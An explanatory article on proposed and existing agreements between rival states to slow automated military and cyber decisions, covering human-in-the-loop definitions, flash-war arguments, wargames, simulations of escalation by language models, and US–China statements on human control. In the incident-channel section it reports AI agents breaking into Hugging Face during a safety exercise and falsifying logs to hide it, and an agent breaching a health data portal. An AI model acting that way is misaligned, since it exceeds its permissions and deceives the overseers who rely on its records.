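# Agreements between rivals to limit the speed of automated decisions

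## What does it mean for rivals to limit how fast their machines decide?

Armed forces, stock exchanges and operators of computer networks use software that detects an event, works out what it is and acts on it, often faster than a person could follow. Under an agreement to limit the speed of automated decisions, competitors each slow this process down, or interrupt it at certain points, on the understanding that the others will do the same. The concern is that each competitor gains by being quicker than the rest, while all of them run a higher risk of an accident that nobody has time to stop. Competing US stock exchanges already operate under limits of this sort. Much less exists between states. The United States and China issued a statement in 2024 about keeping nuclear decisions under human control, and there are some proposals for weapons and cyber operations, along with much discussion.

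### Decision tempo

Decision tempo means both how long a system takes to get from detecting something to acting on it and how many such actions it takes per unit of time. In a hypothetical coastal battery that shoots down missiles, the radar picks up an object at second 0 (detection). By second 3, the software has compared the object's speed and course with those of known missiles and labelled it hostile (assessment). At second 4 it decides to fire an interceptor (decision), and at second 5 the interceptor leaves the launcher (action). If an officer must read the screen and approve the shot, which takes 30 seconds, the interceptor launches at second 35.

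The delay before each shot and the number of shots approved per minute can vary independently. One officer who needs 30 seconds per shot can approve two shots a minute. Ten officers working at once can approve twenty, though each shot still takes just as long. A rule requiring a delay may therefore fail to limit the rate, and officers may get no more time to think under a rule that caps the rate.

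The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran in February 2026 gives an idea of real rates. US forces used the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence and helps staff pick and assign targets. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the count after one month at 13,000, or a little over 400 a day.

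The US admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that people always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI can cut some work from hours, or sometimes days, to seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that quotes him, adds that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. These figures don't measure how long anyone looked at a given target, and planners may have chosen many of the targets weeks ahead.

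### Where a person can stand

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. Legal writers still use the same wording, including DiNapoli in *The End of the Loop* (2026). A weapon with a human *in* the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with a human *out of* the loop acts without any human input.

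In the coastal battery, an officer in the loop must approve each shot, which adds a delay of 30 seconds, while an officer who supervises with a veto adds none. The interceptor still launches at second 5 unless she stops it, and she has about two seconds to do so after the hostile label appears. This is why Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a supervisor, if the supervision is very limited. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer whom the organisation cites as a proponent of such weapons, wrote that oversight would not work if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

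An officer in the loop can also end up approving decisions without judging them. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a 2024 CSET study as saying that Maven's ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If one person made those decisions one after another, each would get 3.6 seconds. That figure is crude, since a commander has a staff, but it helps explain why campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a contested standard under which a person must have the information, time and authority to judge a use of force.

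The labels also depend on which part of the process one looks at. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a preset volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the intercept. There is a human in the loop if the loop includes the launch, but not if it covers only the guidance. An agreement that promised a "human in the loop" without naming a step would let each side choose which step to count.

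### Four forms of limit

A tempo limit is any agreed rule that slows or interrupts automated action. It can take four forms, here with an invented example of each:

- A minimum delay: the battery waits 20 seconds between labelling an object hostile and firing at it.
- A cap on the rate of actions: a state's cyber-defence software disables no more than five foreign servers an hour.
- A pause on a trigger: once any armed drone in a border zone has fired, all of them hold fire for ten minutes (the circuit breakers of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices cross a preset threshold, belong here).
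- A human checkpoint: software may aim a missile, but the missile stays in its launcher until an officer authorises the shot.

Each of these limits has drawbacks. A battery that must wait 20 seconds before firing cannot intercept a target that arrives in 15. Human Rights Watch noted in 2012 that many countries had defences programmed to respond automatically to incoming munitions, and navies seem unlikely to give those up. A workable limit would probably have to exempt these defences or cover other decisions instead.

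Delays, rate caps and triggered pauses limit how fast machines act, but they don't require a human to make the decision. A battery that waits the required 20 seconds and then fires with nobody in the room has complied fully. Other rules specify the human's role without limiting speed. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons defines "semi-autonomous" systems as those that engage only targets selected by a human operator. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, points out that such a system can still control the means and timing of its attack. Similarly, the line on human control in the US–Chinese statement of 2024 concerns who makes the nuclear decision and sets no minimum time for making it.

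A human checkpoint both involves a person in the decision and limits its speed, because a process that has to wait for a person cannot run faster than the person does. But an officer who approves a shot every 3.6 seconds technically meets the requirement while adding almost no delay, so a party that cares about time may want a minimum delay as well.

### Why neither side slows down alone

A state that thought its machines dangerously fast could slow them on its own, but it would then face an opponent who had not. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes an unannounced April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's doctrine on how US forces choose targets. According to the doctrine, a human initiates actions under current practice, but in future AI would initiate them and a human would monitor. It adds that the speed of war and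 the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

Some Chinese military writers hold a corresponding view. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) described thinkers in the Chinese armed forces who expect a battlefield "singularity", a point past which human thought cannot keep pace with combat. However, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey by the American research organisation CNA, found that only a minority of Chinese writers expect machines to replace people completely. American planners still have to allow for the possibility that the minority view will prevail, and Chinese planners who read the Pentagon's doctrine have to make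 a similar allowance for the United States.

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that competition pushes militaries to take people out of the loop, whether or not they want to. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* says more bluntly that a state will use autonomous technology if its survival depends on it, with or without people in the loop.

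If both sides speed up, neither gets ahead, and both lose time in which somebody might have noticed a mistake. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) calls the worst outcome a "flash war", after the flash crashes in which trading algorithms have sent markets tumbling within minutes. In a flash war, which remains a conjecture, rival automated systems would escalate a conflict by reacting to each other before people could intervene. Rodriguez retells a famous example of how the lost time might matter. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles on his screen. He reasoned that a real attack would have emptied the silos, and correctly guessed that the machine was broken.

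Each side also has difficulty seeing whether the other has slowed its systems. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind, because the difference is in the software. They think restrictions on AI in nuclear command and control would probably be completely invisible to an adversary. A state that slowed its own systems would therefore have little more than its rival's word that the rival had done the same.

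All of this assumes that speed wins wars, or at least that a side without it loses. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His example is Iran, where nearly nine months of war and many thousands of strikes had brought no conclusive result. If Feldstein is right, a side that slows down gives up less than the planners fear, and rivals should find it easier to agree on restraint, though I would not rely much on that argument.

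One war is limited evidence, and Iran is weaker than the United States. The lost seconds might matter more against an opponent of similar strength.

### With and without an authority above the rivals

Competing stock exchanges in the United States halt trading together when prices move too far, because a regulator oversees all of them and requires it. An exchange that halts loses no business to its competitors, since they have to stop too. Foreign Policy observes that battlefields have no equivalent of these circuit breakers, which regulators gave the markets.

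States have no regulator that can impose limits on them, as the talks on autonomous weapons show. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an international instrument. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a legally binding one by the end of the year. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss such arms, agreed only to two years of work on an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Most states favoured binding rules but could not oblige the states that have the technology to accept them. Those states, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

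Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the history of arms control that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on its success. They argue that states keep their agreements mostly because of reciprocity, with each holding back for fear that the other would respond in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This is a problem for limits on decision speed, because a state cannot respond to a breach it has not noticed.

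### Arms control and confidence-building measures

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of certain weapons, or of features of weapons. One example is New START, the US–Russian treaty that capped strategic nuclear arms until it expired in February 2026. A confidence-building measure makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without changing either side's forces, and is usually voluntary and non-binding. War on the Rocks (2026), an online defence magazine, gives as an example the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the United States used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. It also cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which aimed to reduce the risk of crises between the two navies, and classes the AI dialogue and incident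 channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure too.

Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces required by the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The measures still have some use when a party abandons them, because a departure from the expected pattern can serve as a warning.

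Whether a tempo limit counts as arms control or as a confidence-building measure depends on the definition used. Under Lamberth and Scharre's definition, which includes informal and even tacit restraint, a 20-second delay is arms control because it governs how a state uses a weapon. War on the Rocks says the US–Chinese plans are not arms control, partly because they have no enforcement and no way for one party to verify that the other is complying. By that standard, an unverified promise to wait 20 seconds would look more like a confidence-building measure. The two kinds of measure differ more clearly in what a state gives up. Telling a rival when a coastal battery has switched to automatic fire sacrifices some secrecy, while making the battery wait delays every shot by 20 seconds, so the state needs some reason to believe that its rival is waiting as long.

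## How strong is the evidence that rival machines could escalate a conflict by themselves?

There is no known case of two automated systems starting a war by reacting to each other. A state deciding whether a 20-second delay is worthwhile must rely on indirect evidence: a theoretical argument, a few wargames, simulations with language models (the software behind AI chatbots) and some false alarms that people caught in time. This evidence gives good reason to worry about a few kinds of very fast system, but much less support to the idea that machines could turn a crisis into a large war before anyone noticed.

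### How a flash war would start

The German political scientist Frank Sauer compared adversaries' automated systems to stock-market algorithms two years before Paul Scharre wrote about flash wars in *Foreign Policy*. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, Sauer (2016) argued that the rapid interaction of two adversaries' systems "could never be trained, tested, nor truly foreseen", and that this might escalate a crisis into war. He and the physicist Jürgen Altmann developed the argument in a 2017 article on strategic stability.

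An invented example shows why testing is the problem. Two states each defend their networks with software that disables the servers an attack seems to come from. State A's software disables three servers for every two A loses, and state B's disables four for every five B loses. B's programmers may even think their software calms a conflict, since it always disables fewer servers than B has lost. But each round, with one response from each side, multiplies the damage by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Suppose a fault knocks out ten of A's servers and A's software attributes it to an attack by B. A disables 15 servers, B responds by disabling 12, A disables 18, and so on. At one second per response, B's response disables about 154 servers after 30 seconds and about 2,400 after a minute.

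If A had chosen a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.5, each round would have done 0.96 times the damage of the round before, and the exchange would have died out. Neither state can work out alone whether an exchange will grow or die out, because that depends on both ratios and each state keeps its own ratio secret.

Requiring human approval would slow the exchange without changing the ratios. If officers on both sides took ten minutes to approve each response, the exchange would get through only three rounds in an hour, and B's latest response would disable 17 servers. That would give someone an hour to telephone the other side. B could also stop the growth alone by capping its responses at 20 servers, which would limit A's to 30. But B would then lose 30 servers for every 20 it disabled, so it has a reason to want A to accept a cap too.

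The example assumes that both states let software act rather than only advise, and that each response triggers a larger one. Market crashes like the one in May 2010 show that separately designed algorithms can produce results nobody intended. They are weaker evidence about war, because an algorithm can complete a trade by sending a message, while most military operations also need ships, aircraft and people.

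### Wargames with human players

In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It reports on a wargame in which people commanded heavily automated forces in a future East Asian conflict. One of its main findings is that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation", meaning that a side escalated without intending to.

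Junichi Fukuda's outline of the game's moves, written for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives speed less prominence. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American side did not understand why. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, in which an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank. Japan and the United States sent out anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, the first loss of life in the game. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

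Fukuda names two factors behind this: the machines' behaviour was hard to interpret, and attacking an unmanned target seemed a small step. None of the moves he lists required a reaction within seconds. When the allies switched their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous operation during an exercise, China only watched. Speed may have mattered more within individual moves than the outline shows, but a 20-second delay would not have made the lone destroyer easier to interpret.

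According to Fukuda, RAND judged escalation less likely where people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, as on the Japanese and American side, and much more likely where machines decided and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. Adding a human checkpoint moves a force towards the first arrangement. The drawback in the game was that the more cautious Japanese and American side left the initiative to China.

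This was one exploratory game, and other players might have behaved differently. A War on the Rocks article on wargaming recommends designing games like experiments, with controlled variables and enough repetitions for statistical analysis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* came closer to this with crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023. Varying the level of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which counts against the idea that a rival's AI makes leaders reckless. However, the trial examined how people deal with uncertainty about a rival's machines, so it provides little evidence about how machines react to each other.

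### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can repeatedly simulate a crisis with language models playing both sides. In an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five models chose among 27 set options, from negotiating to starting a conflict, over a simulated 14-day crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports in its summary that all five were prone to sudden escalation, even nuclear escalation, with no predictable pattern. The same summary describes another test in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

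*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–Chinese crisis. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly influenced by how the scenario was framed.

Payne, of King's College London, then ran a more elaborate simulation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to thermonuclear launch.

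No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Deadlines made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of those with a time limit. Each model played just 12 games against the other two, so each of these shares is based on only a few games. Still, the results suggest that testing a model in a calm scenario could give a military a misleading idea of how it would behave under pressure.

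These experiments support one assumption of the flash-war argument, that responses to a rival tend to grow. They don't test the assumption about speed, because the games proceeded in turns and no human was trying to keep up. No state is known to let a language model decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so bad advice is a more likely problem. War on the Rocks points out that some models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lean towards nuclear options in simulated crises, and that such tools could bias the decisions of the people who consult them.

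### Errors that people caught

A case from spring 2026 shows how bad AI analysis can reach military commanders. During the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false.

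According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which relays details from CNN, an analyst used a chatbot to examine public information together with secret signals intelligence, and the chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officials took for ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. One source said the report "almost started a war".

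The story relies on unnamed sources, four for the move towards an interception and two for the boarding party. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was. Even if every detail is right, no Chinese machine took part and people made each decision after the analysis, so the incident was not developing into a flash war. Boarding a ship takes preparation, and this probably saved the situation by leaving time for a second look.

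The standard example of a useful human pause is Stanislav Petrov's response to the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. The warning satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. Petrov was supposed to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead because he reasoned that a real attack would have been much larger. He drew on his general knowledge of strategy, not on the warning system, and software that forwarded every alarm would not have taken that knowledge into account.

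The Petrov case alone cannot prove that human checkpoints prevent wars. Petrov controlled no missiles, and his superiors might have dismissed the warning. Another officer might have passed it on, and the same reasoning would have led an officer to dismiss a real but small attack. The case also involved one faulty system, and no rival system was reacting to it.

People may also fail to use the time a checkpoint gives them. Defense One (2026) cites research from Wharton, a US business school, which found that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the results are wrong. Officers with special training may do better, but if they don't, a checkpoint delays decisions without adding much human judgement.

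### How much of a war can machines speed up?

Sceptics of the flash-war argument point out that forces take time to move even if software decides in a second. A warship travelling at 30 knots takes nine hours to cover 500 kilometres. Removing a 30-second approval hardly shortens that voyage, and leaders can call the ship back along the way. The objection applies to most movements of armies and fleets, but it is weaker once the two sides have weapons within range of each other, and it barely applies to cyber operations.

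A brief exchange between machines could also set off a slower crisis. Cyber software might accidentally damage a rival's nuclear command, control and communications. These are the sensors, links, procedures and people a state relies on to warn of an attack and to order and carry out nuclear strikes. The rival could mistake the damage for preparation for a first strike. People would then have hours to make the dangerous decisions, but they would be reacting to damage that nobody had chosen to cause.

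Wars also need political decisions. Another RAND study, written for the US Air Force, found that a single technology typically enables a failure of deterrence without being its main cause. According to the study, the risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate the classic causes, a situation that may be emerging. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks but concludes that stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate has less need to act on a warning before checking it.

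Automation can give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 10 minutes to confirm the launch, leaders have 20 minutes left. Software that confirmed it just as reliably in two minutes would leave them 28. Sauer mentions a similar argument that a weapon with no instinct for self-preservation could delay returning fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Whether this makes a crisis safer depends on how the state uses the extra time, since it could launch eight minutes sooner. An agreement that slowed the whole process would lose those minutes, so it makes more sense to limit only the final action, not detection and assessment.

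### Where the loop really is short

A flash war requires fast reactions, and each side's action must also trigger the other's. Fukuda, following the RAND report, separates systems that work at machine speed from those slow enough for people to take part. Fukuda puts cyber and electronic warfare in the fast group because a defender who waited for human approval would respond too late. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, made an exception for the same two fields in 2016 when he said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines. In both fields each side can attack and respond through software alone, so the flash-war argument is strongest there.

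Missile defence is just as fast but usually doesn't create a loop in which each side's machines react to the other's. When a ship's automatic gun destroys an incoming missile, the rival's machines have no new attack to respond to. Fukuda notes that a defence could still shoot down a civilian aircraft by mistake. Sauer also mentions systems that automatically fire back at the source of incoming munitions, and two such systems facing each other across a border would form a loop. An agreement could delay only the return fire and still allow both sides to shoot down whatever is flying at them.

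Drones are harder to classify by speed. Fukuda counts swarms and loitering weapons, which search an area for targets, among the slower systems, whose attacks a person has time to approve, but that may not be true at close range. Two drones flying towards each other at 50 metres a second each close a gap of one kilometre in ten seconds, a third of the time that the officer in the coastal battery needed for one approval. Such a skirmish might kill nobody, but in the RAND game unmanned aircraft were lost just before a crewed submarine was sunk. A limit for drones would probably have to depend on how close they are to each other as well as their type.

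Leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons may have little time, mainly because a land-based missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, and one launched from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. Slower software would not give them more time. An agreement about nuclear decisions can therefore do more by ensuring that a person makes them, and has the means to question a warning, than by setting a minimum delay.

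## What have the United States and China agreed about human control?

After a meeting in Lima in 2024, the United States and China both published one short sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. It covers only the decision to use them. In 2026 they added plans for talks on AI and for a channel to report incidents. A member of President Trump's cabinet has also described a much broader understanding about military action, but neither government seems to have published a text of it.

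### The sentence from Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese readout (the summary a government publishes after a meeting) also listed the point about nuclear weapons among the things the two presidents had agreed on. China had never made such a statement before (NHPR, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024).

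Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, briefed reporters the same day (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). He called the statement important, but didn't believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. His longer-term worry was that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might be unable to agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and he thought a straightforward principle was a good place to start.

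Sullivan also distinguished the Lima statement from arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. He classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning efforts to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He would not predict any further steps because those depended on China. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

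### What the sentence leaves out

A hypothetical missile warning shows how little the Lima sentence covers. A state's satellites detect missiles that will arrive in 30 minutes. By minute 2, software has classified them as a nuclear attack, and by minute 4 it has discarded the sensor readings that don't fit that classification. At minute 6 it shows the country's leader three possible responses, with the largest strike ranked first, and the leader chooses that one at minute 7. A human has decided to use nuclear weapons, so on a plain reading the state has kept its promise. But software supplied the list of options and everything the leader knew about the missiles.

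On that reading, the sentence does not cover early warning or decision support (software that recommends what to do). A state could give a machine Stanislav Petrov's 1983 job of passing on warnings without breaking the Lima promise, as long as a person further up still made the final decision.

The sentence also doesn't mention targeting. Software could choose the targets in a nuclear war plan years before any crisis, leaving the leader to approve or reject the plan as a whole. The sentence doesn't apply to conventional weapons or cyber operations either, even when they hit a rival's nuclear command system, making a nuclear decision more likely.

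The two governments have not published definitions of "control" or "decision". A leader might, early in a crisis, switch on a system that will retaliate by itself if the capital is destroyed. The agreed wording could mean that the leader made the decision when switching the system on, or that the machine makes it, since the leader may be dead by the time the missiles leave. A stricter reading of "control", closer to what campaigners mean by meaningful human control, would require the leader to have reliable information and enough time to question it. The sentence would then also cover much of the warning system, but neither government has said that it reads the sentence this way.

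The two leaders did not set up any way to verify compliance. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a leader weighs a command system's recommendation or merely confirms it.

### Wider wordings that China and the United States have turned down

The United States had already promised more than this in 2022, in a paper with Britain and France for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments said they would keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the steps between minutes 2 and 6 of the invented warning, when software identifies the attack and draws up the options, and "executing" covers crews receiving the order and launching after the decision.

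This promise is wider but not obviously stricter. Somebody would have to decide which actions are "critical", and an analyst who glances at the software's conclusion and forwards it is arguably involved. The three governments are also allies, so none of them gave anything up in return for restraint by a rival.

In September 2024, a conference on military AI in Seoul produced a document with almost the same phrase about informing and executing. China did not endorse it. Two months later, in Lima, China accepted the shorter sentence, which covered only the decision. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position and how, he replied that there had been no such agreement when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in 2023, that there was one now, and that reporters could fill in the gaps. The sequence is weak evidence that China objected to the wider wording, because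 the Seoul document covered military AI in general and Beijing may have disliked other parts of it.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly took up the wider subject in a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution covered the whole system, including warning. Most states that voted supported it, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against. The American vote seems to conflict with the promise of 2022, but it doesn't prove that the United States has dropped that promise. Nuclear powers often reject UN texts about their arsenals for other reasons, and a new president had taken office between the promise and the vote. Still, the wider wording looks unlikely to be part of the next US–Chinese agreement, because the United States and China have now each declined a version of it.

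### Two accounts of the September summit

The Trump administration approached human control through talks on AI in general. After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing a Reuters report, described the planned talks as the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration.

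Shortly before Xi's return visit in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to War on the Rocks, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers should be more transparent with each other.

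The governments then described the summit differently. According to the Chinese readout, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", should jointly prevent its misuse, and hold that AI "must be kept under human control". This principle is much broader than the one from Lima because it applies to every use of AI, including civilian ones, but it is also vaguer and doesn't mention weapons. The passages that War on the Rocks quotes from the American readout are about procedure. They describe a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents".

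The two accounts don't contradict each other. Beijing may have chosen to publicise a principle and Washington a mechanism. But if one government later accused the other of breaking the September understanding, each could cite its own account.

Even the name of the technology is unsettled. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese government's published accounts continued to use "AI". Trump uses the new term for all AI, but most people in the field reserve it for systems far more capable than any human. A government that wanted to avoid a rule on "super intelligence" could therefore argue that the rule doesn't cover the software in its missile battery.

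### What an incident channel could do

Berkowitz noted that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what they would tell each other. Several American specialists suggested answers to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into computers in either country. Agents have already carried out such break-ins. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

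Triolo said two steps would have to come first. Each government would need a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on incidents it hasn't heard about. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He also expected the channel to need its own technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would set the threshold for notification at serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

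His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident touched nuclear command and control, she said, both leaders should be told quickly. But the affected government may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. A message such as "this was our software, we did not order it, and we are shutting it down" could help if the other side believes it, but a state that had ordered the attack could send the same message.

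An incident channel is also only as fast as the people who use it. In the earlier example of two cyber defences retaliating against each other, the damage would multiply before an official could pick up a telephone, unless each response had to wait for an officer's approval. The channel is therefore much more useful to states that have also slowed their automated systems. Without such a limit, officials would mostly use it to explain the damage afterwards, which might still keep people from making things worse.

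The other weakness is that either side can stop answering. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but made only limited use of it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Triolo thought an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. Politics may matter at least as much, since China suspended the earlier hotline during a crisis, when the two countries most needed it.

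Separately, the two militaries are working on crisis communication. On 26 September the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the countries would speed up work on a memorandum about preventing crises and communicating during them. A working group of defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November, led by Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei for the Chinese side. They discussed ways to exchange information promptly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. The parts of the Pentagon's statement that UA.News reported do not concern AI or automated weapons, though officers who could reach each other quickly would also be better placed to stop an exchange between machines.

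### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. VOA had reported beforehand that the next round of the AI dialogue should take place around the same time and that the specialists it interviewed did not expect a breakthrough.

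Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, included one sentence about human control of AI in its account of the leaders' meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not say that Trump agreed, and Xi's appeal does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders' approaches as contrasting, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

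A day later Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent went further the same day, in an interview with the business channel CNBC. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, he describes the understanding in three ways:

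- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

He seems to have treated these as the same thing, but they would be very different rules. The first covers every military decision that software makes, down to a coastal battery firing at a single missile. Taken literally, it would forbid the automatic defences that many countries rely on. The second covers only major actions and would keep people involved for as long as each one lasts. The third applies only to the start of a major operation.

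The war against Iran shows how much the versions differ. If "operation" means the whole campaign, the third version would have allowed software to choose and attack all 13,000 of the first month's targets on a single human order given at the start. The first version would have required a person to take part in each of those decisions that software influenced.

The word "involved" is as vague as "major". In its doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon foresees a time when AI initiates actions and a human monitors them. A monitor is arguably involved, so American planners could carry on as before. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", so he seems not to have expected it to hold either side back.

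### Is there a text?

Neither government seems to have published an agreed text of the arrangement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work.

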